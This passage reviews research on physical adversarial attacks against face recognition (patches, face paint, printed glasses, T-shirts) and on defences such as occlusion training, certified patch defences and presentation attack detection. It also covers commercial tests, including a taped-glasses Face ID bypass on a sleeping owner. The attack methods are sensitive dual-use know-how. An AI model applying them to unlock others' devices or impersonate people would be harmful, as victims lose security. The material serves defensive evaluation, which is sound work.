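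Another remedy is an ensemble, in which the attacker minimises the average similarity over several models. Suppose one pattern reduces similarity to 0.10 on one model and 0.60 on another, while a second reduces it to 0.25 and 0.30. An attacker with access only to the first model would choose the first pattern. An attacker using both would choose the second, because its average is 0.275 rather than 0.35, and it is more likely to work on a third model. In *SAP-DIFF* (2025), patches computed on FaceNet alone succeeded against three commercial services in 3.5, 0 and 6 per cent of cases. An ensemble raised the rate modestly, most clearly on one service, which the paper suggests may resemble a model in the ensemble. Attackers can also vary the pictures during the search, for example by resizing or compressing them at random. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing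 used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), this reduces overfitting too.

### A forehead patch built from scores alone

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, September 2025) describes an attack that needs only similarity scores. The search starts with a blank forehead patch, tries adding various random grey blobs, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats. This greedy search always takes the best immediate step, which can lead to a dead end, so it occasionally starts again. The whole process takes about 10,000 to 20,000 queries to the model.

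They built the patch on ArcFace and compared it with two simpler coverings. The table gives the share of pairs of digital pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild that fell below the threshold.

| Forehead covering | ArcFace (source) | FaceNet (unseen) | SphereFace (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle with no computed pattern | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
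| Computed patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On ArcFace, the pattern causes nearly all the success. On FaceNet, using a stranger's forehead instead of the pattern already succeeds in more than two thirds of cases, so most of the apparent transfer may be due to FaceNet's weakness to any change in that area.

Allowing colours in the patch, rather than only grey, lowered the attack's success rate by about 11 points on ArcFace and 28 on FaceNet. The larger drop on FaceNet, the unseen model, is consistent with overfitting, although a search with more choices may also need more queries to find a good pattern.

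Ten people then wore printed patches and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of video frames and FaceNet in 92 to 99 per cent. None wore a plain patch for comparison, and this omission matters most for FaceNet. The measure also differs from the one used in the digital tests. Kaznacheev and colleagues seem to have counted a frame as misidentified when a stranger in the database scored higher than the wearer's own pictures. A larger database makes this more likely, and the rates were higher with CelebA, the larger of the two databases they used. They acknowledge that people would probably notice the patch.

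### A phone screen in front of a commercial camera

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested a commercial face recognition camera whose model they did not know. Each volunteer held a phone near her mouth with a pattern on its screen, computed on ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace together. A screen avoids the colour errors of printing and lets the attacker change the pattern on the spot.

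For each method, five volunteers tried five patterns five times each, making 125 trials. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 56 per cent of trials with a smoothed pattern and 48 per cent with an unsmoothed one. With three earlier methods, including the mask pattern by Zolfi and colleagues, it failed in 24 to 28 per cent. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the older patterns were not designed for a phone screen.

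Leonenkova and colleagues had argued that smoothing is less necessary on a screen and that leaving it out gives the search more freedom. On the camera, the smoothed pattern succeeded in 70 trials and the unsmoothed one in 60, though with only five people the difference could easily be due to chance. They report that the camera still worked with black, white and randomly patterned screens but give no rates for these controls. The patterns barely affected the online service Face++, where average similarity was 0.76 to 0.78 with the new patterns and 0.78 to 0.80 with the old ones.

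The volunteers were authorised users, who gain little by going unrecognised at a door. Avoiding recognition is more useful on a street with a watchlist camera. People there often hold phones near their mouths, but seldom with the screen facing away from them.

### Painted faces

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of how much weaker an attack can be on real faces than in digital tests. They designed stripes and chevrons for people to wear as face paint at protests and other public events. Their search varied only the colours, width and angle of the shapes, so that anyone could copy the designs without a 3D printer or a projector. They used four models in the search and tested the resulting designs on ten.

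The researchers first used an image generator, GPT-5.2, to add the patterns to 92 photographs of 32 people. They then painted a random pattern and two computed ones on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, including some without paint, from two distances and in five poses. The table shows the recognition accuracy of six of the models against the most effective pattern, and the average for all ten.

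| Model | Real face, no paint | Real face, random pattern | Generated picture, best pattern | Real face, best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2 version) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| SFace | 98.9% | 90.2% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 16.8% | 97.2% |
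| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

Judging by the generated pictures, the best pattern would leave the models right about a quarter of the time. On real faces, the models were right four times in five, and random paint alone accounts for about a quarter of the drop in accuracy.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the simulation generally ranks both patterns and models correctly. It ranked the three painted patterns correctly, but its ranking of the models was less reliable. IResNet100 had the third-lowest accuracy of the ten on generated pictures and the second-highest on real faces, so anyone using such a simulation to choose a model could choose badly. The researchers also say that larger versions of IResNet resisted the paint, but the smallest, IResNet18, resisted it best.

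Part of the gap comes from the photographs, which were good pictures taken in steady light, all on the same day for each person. The experimenters set each model's threshold from that day's unpainted pictures. The paint lowered similarity scores, but often not below the threshold. A drop of 0.30 takes a clear photograph from 0.80 to 0.50, still above a threshold of 0.42, but takes a poor one from 0.65 to 0.35, which is below it. The paint might therefore work better against a street camera or a stricter threshold. Several participants said their phones would not unlock while they wore it, but this evidence is anecdotal.

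The best pattern came from a search on TransFace, a vision transformer, but it reduced accuracy much more on both versions of FaceNet than on TransFace itself. In the earlier digital tests, chevrons computed on FaceNet also fooled TransFace more often than chevrons computed on TransFace. The search adjusts so few features that it is unlikely to exploit the quirks of a single model. Simple patterns may therefore be weaker to begin with but transfer well to other models.

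### Frames, people and attempts

These studies measure success differently, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the attacks. Guetta and colleagues counted video frames, Zolfi and colleagues counted people, and Leonenkova and colleagues counted attempts. The choice of measure can change whether an attack counts as a success. With the forehead patch, ArcFace still ranked the right person first in 28 to 37 per cent of frames. At ten frames a second, the rate in the make-up corridor, a 60-second video would contain about 170 to 220 such frames. If seven of them also passed the threshold, the corridor system would raise an alert, even though the patch fooled the model in most frames.

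The samples are small, and everyone in the make-up study was between 20 and 28. Participants also knew where the camera was and usually approached it as asked. Facing the camera helps the attack by keeping the pattern in view, but it also helps recognition by giving the model its best picture of the rest of the face.

The choice of models matters more. Most of the targets were public models, and the experiments repeatedly used FaceNet, which dates from 2015. FaceNet was more vulnerable than ArcFace to the forehead patch, and its two versions were the easiest of the ten models to fool with paint on real faces. An average that includes FaceNet is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable a product with a newer model is.

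Almost all the physical results are for dodging, and there is little evidence on impersonation, the main concern at a gate. Xiao and colleagues had one volunteer wear printed frames to imitate three other people. With their best method, his average similarity to the targets was between 0.12 and 0.33 on the two unseen models, but they did not report whether either model would have accepted him. Their digital impersonation rates used thresholds chosen for the highest accuracy on 6,000 pairs of pictures, of which 3,000 showed different people. That is too few to verify a false match rate of one in 100,000, the level NIST used in its mask tests. A stricter threshold would stop more of the attacks.

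Apart from those with 3D meshes, these experiments provide little evidence about presentation attack detection. The hat, make-up, forehead and face-paint studies tested recognition models without it, and Leonenkova and colleagues did not test proprietary defences on their camera. Yet such detection ought to catch objects like a printed rectangle on the forehead or a lit screen over the mouth. Wei and colleagues list shared tests of this detection under varied lighting, and studies of how results change with the threshold, among the benchmarks the field still lacks.

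## Experiments on defences

Researchers have tested four kinds of defence: training the network on covered faces, limiting how much any small area of the picture influences the result, removing suspicious areas from the picture, and checking that the camera sees a genuine face. The tests often used weaker attacks than a determined attacker would try.

### Training on covered faces

Adversarial training is the standard way to harden a network. At each step, software computes a change to the picture that makes the network err, and the network learns to give the right answer despite it. Developers usually limit the change to a few intensity levels per pixel, spread over the whole picture. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik tested networks trained this way against the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues,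 which they added to pictures digitally.

The training helped little. Under a strong attack, even the best of these networks identified fewer than 40 per cent of faces correctly. It identified fewer than 70 per cent of unaltered faces, whereas the original network identified 98.94 per cent. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the network's most common answer, did worse. Its accuracy was below 20 per cent under fairly weak attacks and often near zero under strong ones.

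Both methods worked much better against the changes they were designed for. When an attacker could alter every pixel by up to 8 levels, the original network misclassified every picture, while one trained in stages on changes of up to 16 levels got 73.62 per cent right. The frames defeated it because they are a different kind of change. If d is the number of pixel values, altering all of them by 8 levels gives a total change of length 8√d. A frame that alters 6.5 per cent of them by 127 levels, half the full range, gives 127√(0.065d), or about 32√d, which is four times as long and confined to a small area. Length can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on changes of up to 32 levels were also easy to fool with frames. Their training had included no pictures in which a few pixels changed enormously and the rest stayed the same.

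Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik therefore trained networks on pictures of faces partly covered by rectangles. For each training picture, the software slid a grey rectangle over the face, five pixels at a time, to find the position that most increased the network's error. It then filled the rectangle with a pattern computed to increase the error further, and the network learned to identify the person despite the rectangle. The rectangles covered about 10 per cent of the picture and were not shaped like glasses.

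This made the network much more resistant to the frames. The researchers also tried square stickers, each with a single pattern designed to make many different faces look like one chosen person. The table shows how often three networks still identified the right person.

| Area covered by the sticker | No defence | Trained on whole-picture changes | Trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.30% | 94.15% | 99.30% |
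| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 98.72% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 97.83% |
| 15% | 19.41% | 28.85% | 97.18% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 81.24% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 24.19% |

Training on rectangles protected the network against stickers somewhat larger than the rectangles, but not against stickers two and a half times as large. Training on whole-picture changes left the network more vulnerable to small stickers than it was with no defence.

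The extra work comes during training, and recognition is no slower afterwards. The position search tries about 2,000 places per picture, and the pattern takes another 30 to 50 steps. A shortcut that tests only the 30 most sensitive positions gave slightly less protection against the frames.

Training on rectangles lowered ordinary accuracy on road signs but not on faces. An undefended sign classifier recognised 25 per cent of stop signs under the strongest sticker attack. The training raised this to 90.5 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary signs of all kinds fell from 98.69 to 92.51 per cent. With the shortcut version of the training, the classifier recognised 84 per cent of the attacked stop signs and 95.82 per cent of ordinary signs. The attack test used only 40 pictures of stop signs.

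The face results cover ten celebrities, with no separate figures for people who wear glasses, masks or head coverings. Training on covered faces might well help these people, since the network learns to rely on whatever remains visible, but overall accuracy doesn't measure that benefit.

### Testing the defence on other networks and other objects

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested five face recognition networks and varied what the attacker knew about them. An attacker who lacks the real model has to train a substitute and hope that the attack transfers to the real one. Some substitutes had the right architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers, and some had the right training pictures. The table shows how often dodging succeeded on classifiers with 100 names, averaged over the five networks.

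| Attack | Attacker knows neither | Training pictures only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Patterned face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 99.6% |
| Faint change to the whole picture | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |

Knowing the architecture helped the attacker far more than knowing the training pictures. This may be partly because the researchers built each classifier by adapting a published model of the same architecture. An attacker who knew the architecture could presumably start from the same published model, and the attacker's model would then share many parameters with the target classifier. Developers who build on public models should therefore not expect much protection from keeping their own photographs private.

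The low figures in the first column also don't apply to embedding models. When the attacker had no knowledge of the target, the frames succeeded 79 per cent of the time on an embedding version of VGG-Face and 54 per cent on FaceNet, compared with 23 and 13 per cent on the corresponding classifiers.

Tong and colleagues then retrained all five classifiers on rectangles and attacked them again. The retrained VGG-Face resisted frames and stickers more than 70 per cent of the time, which broadly confirms the earlier result. But patterned face masks still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on four of the five networks. On the fifth, FaceNet, retraining cut the masks' success rate from 100 to 24 per cent but gave much less protection against frames and stickers.

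The mask pattern is a grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells, coarse enough to print on cloth. On networks without the defence, a single pattern shared by 20 people still succeeded in 56 to 91 per cent of cases. All the tests were digital, and a real mask would crease and shift. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that protection measured with one object on one network will hold for another object or network.

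### Letting strips of the picture vote

Occlusion training gives no assurance about patterns that nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated area and size can alter the output for a given image. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes one such defence, in which the network sees only a narrow band of the picture at a time. The network classifies the object from each band separately, and the most common classification becomes the output, so a patch can influence only the classifications from bands that overlap it.

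Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide, the bands are 20 pixels wide and a patch is 30 pixels wide. Bands that reach the right-hand edge continue at the left, so there are 224 band positions, each casting one vote. The patch overlaps the band at 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 of these positions. In the worst case, the attacker switches all 49 votes from the right name to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 98. A lead of more than 98 is therefore safe wherever the patch is and whatever is printed on it.

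If the right name leads by 150 votes to 40, an attack can at worst change the result to 101 to 89, and the right name still wins. If it leads by 140 to 50, an attack could change the result to 91 to 99, and the right name would lose. The system would return the right name for the unaltered picture in both cases, but could certify only the first.

An eyeglass frame 180 pixels wide and 50 high overlaps 180 + 20 − 1 = 199 of the vertical bands. Certification would then require a lead of more than 398 votes, which is impossible with only 224 bands. The frame overlaps only 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 of the horizontal bands, so a lead of more than 138 votes is enough. If every band votes for one of two names, the correct name needs at least 182 of the 224 votes. That would be hard to reach when many bands show only hair, forehead or chin. The network may abstain on an uninformative band, which avoids a wrong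 vote but doesn't add to the lead.

The result also depends on the angle of the glasses. If the wearer tilts her head by ten degrees and the software does not straighten the picture, the frame spans about 81 rows instead of 50. It then overlaps 100 bands, and the required lead rises to more than 200.

Square blocks can be used instead of bands. A block 20 pixels on a side overlaps the 30-pixel patch in 49 × 49 = 2,401 of 50,176 positions, or about 5 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for bands. However, a block contains much less of the image, and trying every position takes 50,176 runs of the network. Levine and Feizi got their best results with vertical bands.

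### What the certificates cost

Certified defences have two accuracy figures. In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022), clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the system classifies correctly after voting. Certified accuracy counts only those pictures where the winning class's lead in votes is also too large for a patch of a given size to overturn.

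On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's voting method reached 83.8 per cent clean accuracy and 57.6 per cent certified accuracy against patches of 5 by 5 pixels. An earlier certified method reached 47.8 per cent clean and 30.3 per cent certified accuracy, and took about six times as long to train. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, Levine and Feizi's method reached 44.6 per cent clean and 13.9 per cent certified accuracy. If a face-recognition gate had the same certified accuracy and opened only for certified matches, it would refuse about 86 of every 100 genuine people.

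Such a gate might work less well for people wearing ordinary glasses or headscarves. Bands that are mostly lens or fabric contain little information about identity, so the correct name would tend to have a smaller lead even without an attack.

Each decision also takes 224 runs of the network instead of one. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that this takes a lot of computation, but that vision transformers reduce it with no substantial loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), however, describes voting methods as often slower and less accurate on such pictures. This accuracy varies with the network, the width of the band and the pictures, so a buyer would need figures for the actual system.

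### Hiding the patch without finding it

A more recent family of certified defences keeps most of the picture visible. PatchCleanser, the best known, covers one part of the picture at a time with a blank mask. The masks are large enough and close enough together that, wherever a patch of the stated size is placed, at least one mask hides it completely.

Suppose a patch makes the network identify Alice as "Bob", and PatchCleanser applies 36 masks to the picture, one at a time. One mask covers the whole patch, and the network predicts "Alice". The other 35 leave some of the patch visible, and the network still predicts "Bob", so a majority vote would give the wrong name. PatchCleanser instead takes the masked picture that produced the minority prediction and adds each of the other masks to it in turn. Because the patch is already covered, the network keeps predicting "Alice" wherever the second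 mask is placed, and the system accepts that name. If a mask had produced "Carol" while part of the patch was still visible, adding the mask that covers the patch would change the prediction back to "Alice", and the disagreement would show that "Carol" was unreliable.

The proof requires the network to identify Alice correctly in the unaltered picture under every pair of masks. This is moderately hard for small patches but very hard for eyeglass frames, because each mask must be at least as large as the frame, and two masks could hide both the eyes and the mouth.

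The published guarantee also falls short of what an operator needs, because it starts from an unaltered picture, while a gate receives pictures that may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that the existing masking methods can't certify a picture once a patch has changed the network's answer. The certificate requires every masked answer to match the unmasked one, but a mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, so the two differ. The system may well return the right name, but it can't certify that name for the operator.

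MRCert solves this by using more masks. If any pair of masks changes the prediction, it looks for a single mask that, once applied, stops any further pair from changing the prediction, and treats that mask as the one covering the patch. It then tests the result with up to three further masks before certifying it. Zhou and colleagues report 35.1 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet pictures that already contain a patch 16 pixels wide, while PatchCURE, the leading earlier method, certified none.

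A patch of that size covers about 0.5 per cent of a 224-pixel picture, less than a twelfth of the area of the 2016 eyeglass frames. The number of checks also grows quickly. With 36 masks, there are 666 ways to apply one or two and 66,711 ways to apply up to four, although the software can stop a check as soon as it finds a disagreement.

### Certificates and faces

None of these certified results is for faces. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) lists voting and PatchCleanser among the defences for face recognition, but the PatchCleanser results it mentions are for image classification. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes a face recognition model certified against changes of limited magnitude rather than against patches whose pixels can take any colour.

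A gate could in principle let each band vote to accept or reject a traveller. Each vote would be based on comparing a strip of face 20 pixels high with the same strip of the stored photograph. An operator who wants no more than one false match in 100,000 comparisons would need far better accuracy than voting has achieved on ImageNet.

The proofs also assume that every pixel outside the patch stays the same, but real glasses cast shadows and reflect light onto the skin. They can also move the points that the software uses to align the face, and a small error there shifts every pixel in the crop. *Filtered-ViT* also objects that real obstructions may be irregular or spread over several places. The proofs remain valid, but they don't cover an attacker who uses a larger patch than they assume or adds a second one. In the band example, two separate 30-pixel patches could change up to 98 votes,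 so the lead needed for safety would rise from more than 98 votes to more than 196.

### Finding and removing the patch

It seems simpler to find the suspicious area and remove it. Software can look for abrupt changes of colour, or for a small region that has an unusually strong influence on the answer. It then blurs the area, blanks it out or paints in what the missing part probably looked like. A version for faces can also use the predictable positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. The extra step can take much less computation than running the recognition network hundreds of times.

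One such defence, which smoothed areas with unusually abrupt changes of colour, was said to give the best results on ImageNet against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. Levine and Feizi recount that other researchers then broke it, cutting its accuracy to 14 per cent, compared with about 71 per cent on unaltered pictures. Band voting had a similar certified accuracy, 13.9 per cent, against patches of the same size. A stronger attack could lower the smoothing defence's 14 per cent, but no attack within the stated patch size could lower band voting's certified figure.

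Defences that look for rough patterns may also miss adversarial eyeglass frames. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues penalised abrupt colour changes when designing such frames, because cameras don't reproduce those changes well. An attacker who smooths a pattern for the camera may therefore get past such a detector without trying to.

Removal also protects better against impersonation than against dodging. Once the software blanks out a pattern that resembles the manager, the wearer no longer looks like him or her. But if the pattern covers the eyes of someone on a watchlist, the system still has to recognise her from the rest of her face after the pattern is blanked out. Zolfi and colleagues found that even a plain mask can sharply lower similarity scores. Painting in the missing area may not help, because the software has no information about that person's eyes and can only generate plausible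 ones. For a watchlist, alerting an officer to the suspicious pattern may be more useful than removing it.

The same software could remove a patterned headscarf, a printed mask or bright spectacles from the image of someone who is not attacking the system, making her harder to recognise for the same reason as the dodger. This problem wouldn't show up in a test on bare faces and would be easy to miss in an average over a large dataset.

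### Why so many defences failed

Many published defences looked effective because their designers tested them on patterns computed for an undefended network. An adaptive attack includes the defence in the computation. Let L be the loss for the name the attacker wants, and let D be the score that a patch detector gives to the picture, with higher values meaning more suspicious. Instead of minimising L alone, an adaptive attacker looks for the change r that minimises

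L(x + r, target) + κ · D(x + r)

where κ sets how much weight she gives to avoiding detection. Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 and a suspicion score of 0.9, while another has a loss of 0.3 and a score of 0.2. An attacker who ignores the detector chooses the first and gets caught. With κ = 1, the totals are 1.0 and 0.5, so an adaptive attacker chooses the second. A designer who tests only the first kind of pattern may report an excellent detection rate.

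Some defences also appear strong because they make working patterns harder to find without removing them. A step that deletes everything above a cut-off gives gradient descent no useful direction, so the attack stalls. The attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation while computing the pattern, as Sharif and colleagues did with the Viola–Jones detector. If the defence makes random changes to the picture, she can average over many of them, as she already does over poses. She can also use a search that needs only scores, like the one used to make the forehead patch.

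Tong and colleagues note that adaptive attacks had defeated many defences for face recognition, and chose to test adversarial training because they had not defeated it. The method adds no separate detector or filter, so an ordinary white-box attack on the retrained network takes the defence into account. Its failures against patterned masks are therefore more informative than a detector's success against old patterns. Its good results are also more credible, though only for the objects and networks that the researchers tried.

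### Faces printed on T-shirts

Presentation attack detection is a separate check that leaves the recognition network unchanged. In *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) tested it on an attack that the detectors' developers had not prepared for. They printed 100 computer-generated faces on white T-shirts. Eight people wore the shirts in eight poses, producing 1,608 pictures.

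Three common face detectors mistook the printed faces for real ones in more than 99 per cent of pictures on average. They usually found the wearer's own face too, even behind a medical mask, and detecting both faces might make a system stop or call for help. When the wearers covered their faces with their hands, the detectors found the real face in only 8 per cent of pictures and the printed one in 99 per cent. The occluder doesn't need a pattern in this attack because it only has to hide the real face.

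Ibsen and colleagues then cut out the printed faces and compared them with other pictures of the same invented people. At a threshold that wrongly accepted one ordinary impostor in 1,000, ArcFace accepted 92.7 per cent of the printed faces and a commercial system accepted 96.7 per cent. The rates rose to 98.9 and 99.6 per cent when the printed photograph was the exact one on file, which an attacker could get from a stolen passport, for example.

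A stricter threshold is unlikely to help much against a printed photograph, which shows the target's face accurately. Imperfect imitations are easier to stop with a stricter threshold. Ibsen and colleagues cite an earlier study of custom silicone masks in which two commercial systems accepted up to 28.2 per cent of attempts at a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000, but resisted the masks at the stricter rate of one in 10,000.

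The researchers tested five attack-detection methods, none of which had been trained on T-shirts. When set to miss 10 per cent of attacks, each method wrongly rejected the following share of genuine pictures.

| Method | Genuine pictures rejected |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer, colour picture | 56.6% |
| Network trained on colour and depth, using colour only | 52.3% |
| The same network, using colour and depth | 50.4% |
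| Comparison with genuine faces only, colour picture | 33.2% |
| Variation in depth across the face | 25.6% |
| The last two methods combined | 13.5% |

A depth camera measures the distance to each point, so it can distinguish a flat photograph from a face. But adding depth barely improved the trained network, probably because the camera and person were arranged differently in its training pictures. A simple measure of how much the depth varies across the face did much better. Even so, a printed face has some depth because of creases and the wearer's body.

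At a gate with 10,000 genuine travellers a day, the combined method would stop about 1,350 of them and still miss one T-shirt attack in ten. Cutting missed attacks to one in 20 would raise false alarms to about 1,850 a day. These rates may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers scaled the two scores using the same pictures they tested them on. The genuine pictures showed people facing the camera, and the published rates don't separate out people wearing glasses, masks or head coverings.

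The poor results are typical of unfamiliar attacks. In an earlier test, the developers of the vision transformer method left out one type of attack at a time during training, and the method's average error was 6.7 per cent. The comparable figure for T-shirts was 25.8 per cent.

### Checking where the face is

All five methods examined only the cropped face. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, used the whole picture instead. One program draws a box around each face, and another draws a box around each person. The system then measures how far the top of the lowest face box is below the top of the highest person box. A real face might begin 20 pixels below the top of the person's head, while a face on a T-shirt begins several hundred pixels lower.

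This check separated all 1,608 T-shirt pictures from 152 genuine ones without an error, but the genuine pictures showed only 19 people. Even if the 152 pictures were independent, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 2 per cent. Because there are eight pictures of each person, the sample is effectively closer to 19, and the limit is closer to 16 per cent. The researchers also describe no separate set of pictures for testing the threshold. The check needs little extra computing, since the system needs a face detector anyway and adds only a person detector.

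The check assumes that the camera sees one person, which is reasonable at a border gate that admits one traveller at a time. Elsewhere, a child standing in front of a parent could trigger it, because the child's face is far below the top of the parent's head. A harmless T-shirt with a singer's face on it could also trigger the check, although the traveller could close her jacket and try again.

Ibsen and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they acknowledge that an attacker could try to get past the check simply by holding the printed face in front of her own, where a face should be. They suggest combining the check with conventional attack detection, which looks for signs of paper or a screen within the face itself.

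Checking the position or depth of the face would not reveal patterned glasses, because the wearer has a real face in the right place and the frames are shaped like real ones. Infrared cameras may be more useful, because printed colours can look quite different in infrared light, and a pattern computed for visible light may lose its effect. Researchers have already assembled collections of pictures for training such detectors. One of them, HQ-WMCA, combines colour, depth, heat and infrared pictures of 51 people, and its attacks include glasses, wigs and make-up as well as masks and printed photographs. A developer who trains on it has to include enough genuine people in ordinary glasses, or the detector may learn to treat any glasses as an attack.

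## Tests of commercial face recognition and driver-assistance products

A phone or car combines a recognition model with its own camera and decision threshold, and often with extra checks that laboratory experiments leave out. Testers have fooled some commercial products with printed glasses, tape and altered road signs. Similar attacks failed on other products, and laboratory success rates poorly predicted which products would resist.

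### Printed glasses and locked phones

*Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reports that RealAI, a Chinese team that grew out of Tsinghua University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested printed glasses on 20 phones. RealAI had computed the printed pattern from a photograph of the person whose phone it wanted to unlock. The glasses unlocked all 19 Android phones but not the one iPhone, an iPhone 11. They also got past the face checks of about a dozen apps.

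This is physical impersonation, the most worrying attack on a phone, and the success rate is surprisingly high. In the digital tests by Xiao and colleagues, the best method passed as the target on an unseen model in only 58 per cent of cases. Repeated attempts could explain part of the difference. If each attempt had a 40 per cent chance of success and a phone allowed five, 92 per cent of phones would open, provided the attempts were independent. The count of unlocked phones doesn't show how many attempts each one took, how many people wore the glasses, or how many different recognition models the phones contained. If most of the phones ran similar software, the 19 successes are closer to a single result than to 19 independent ones.

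The count also does not show how much the computed pattern contributed. Xiao and colleagues found that simply pasting in part of the target's face sometimes works too, so RealAI's result needs to be compared with that of a plain cut-out of the owner's eyes. Some Android phones of that period accepted much simpler imitations. PhoneArena describes a test in which the magazine Forbes tried a painted 3D-printed head on four Android phones and an iPhone X. The head took three days to make and cost more than $370. It fooled Android phones but not the iPhone.

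Apple's Face ID probably resisted both attacks because it projects more than 30,000 invisible dots of near-infrared light to map the shape of the face, rather than relying on an ordinary photograph. A pattern computed for visible light may not work in infrared, and flat paper doesn't have the shape of the owner's eyes.

Routine phone tests may not include computed patterns. The security company IOActive (2022) published a procedure that tests phones with photographs on a screen and simple paper masks made from a photograph. A phone could pass that test and still unlock for someone wearing glasses with a computed pattern.

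### Taped glasses and a sleeping owner

Face ID normally checks that the user's eyes are open and looking at the phone, so that nobody can unlock the phone by holding it up to its sleeping owner. In *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, Chen, Ma and Ma (2019), who worked for the Chinese company Tencent, defeated this check with ordinary glasses that had tape on the lenses. They put the glasses on the owner, unlocked the phone and transferred money through a payment app.

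Face ID matched the face correctly, because it belonged to the phone's owner. The attack was neither dodging nor impersonation, so a lower false match rate would not have prevented it. Chen and colleagues found that Face ID stopped measuring depth around the eyes once it recognised glasses. They attributed this weakness to Apple's decision to let people unlock their phones in sunglasses, which made the check easier to pass with any glasses on. They recommended that Apple check the depth and texture of the eyes even behind glasses.

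Their paper describes a demonstration and gives no success rate. MacRumors' *Researchers Demonstrated Method for Bypassing Face ID on an 'Unconscious' Victim's iPhone* (2019) pointed out that nobody else had confirmed the result, and that an attacker would have to put the glasses on the owner without waking them. Apple may have changed the check since 2019, so the test is better evidence of a type of design mistake than of a flaw in current iPhones.

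### Glasses sold to defeat face recognition

Several companies now sell glasses to people who don't want cameras to recognise them. PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* describes sunglasses from Solir Optics, which cost $70 to $100, and a lens coating called ID Guard from the retailer Zenni. Both block infrared light.

IPVM, a company that tests security equipment, tried infrared-blocking sunglasses and $25 sunglasses on five commercial video recognition systems. All five identified the wearer in both pairs, according to CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026). CaraComp sells face recognition, so it has an interest in this result, but IPVM has experience with such tests. Biometric Update describes an earlier IPVM evaluation of systems from eight suppliers, with people wearing accessories and in normal, low and infrared light. The systems'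 accuracy was often below the 99 per cent or more that suppliers claimed.

The result for phones is less clear. CaraComp says in one place that Face ID also recognised the wearer and in another that the glasses can interfere with it. In a test by the news site 404 Media, Zenni's glasses prevented Face ID from unlocking an iPhone. The glasses also blacked out the wearer's eyes in infrared photographs, but did little against an ordinary camera in daylight.

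Most shop and street cameras use visible light by day, so infrared-blocking lenses affect their images little more than ordinary glasses do. The lenses work better against devices that emit their own infrared light, because that light must pass through them twice. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses* (2026) says the lenses block about 80 per cent of infrared. If a fifth gets through in each direction, the sensor receives only 4 per cent of the infrared light it would otherwise get from the eyes. CaraComp reports that matches fell by about 90 per cent under infrared light, but also that the lenses hid no more of the face than ordinary sunglasses when lit at 850 nanometres, a wavelength that night cameras often use. These statements are hard to reconcile without IPVM's full results.

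Biometric Update's *Reflectacles develops eyewear to bypass facial recognition systems* quotes the maker's claim that its glasses block infrared face mapping and recognition by cameras that use infrared for illumination. The claim doesn't cover ordinary cameras in daylight.

An infrared-blocking lens removes light before it reaches the sensor. It needs no knowledge of the recognition model and can at best make the wearer harder to recognise. The 2016 eyeglass frames instead use an optimised pattern that must reach the sensor. This pattern can make the wearer resemble a chosen person. IPVM's result therefore doesn't show whether optimised frames would have fooled the five systems, and RealAI's doesn't show whether a $100 pair of sunglasses protects anyone's privacy.

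An attacker can also compute a pattern for infrared cameras. Cohen and Sharif designed a wearable accessory to mislead near-infrared face recognition and tested the attack on six models, with and without defences. Many access-control systems use near-infrared cameras, and some people expected these cameras to be more secure because infrared images vary less.

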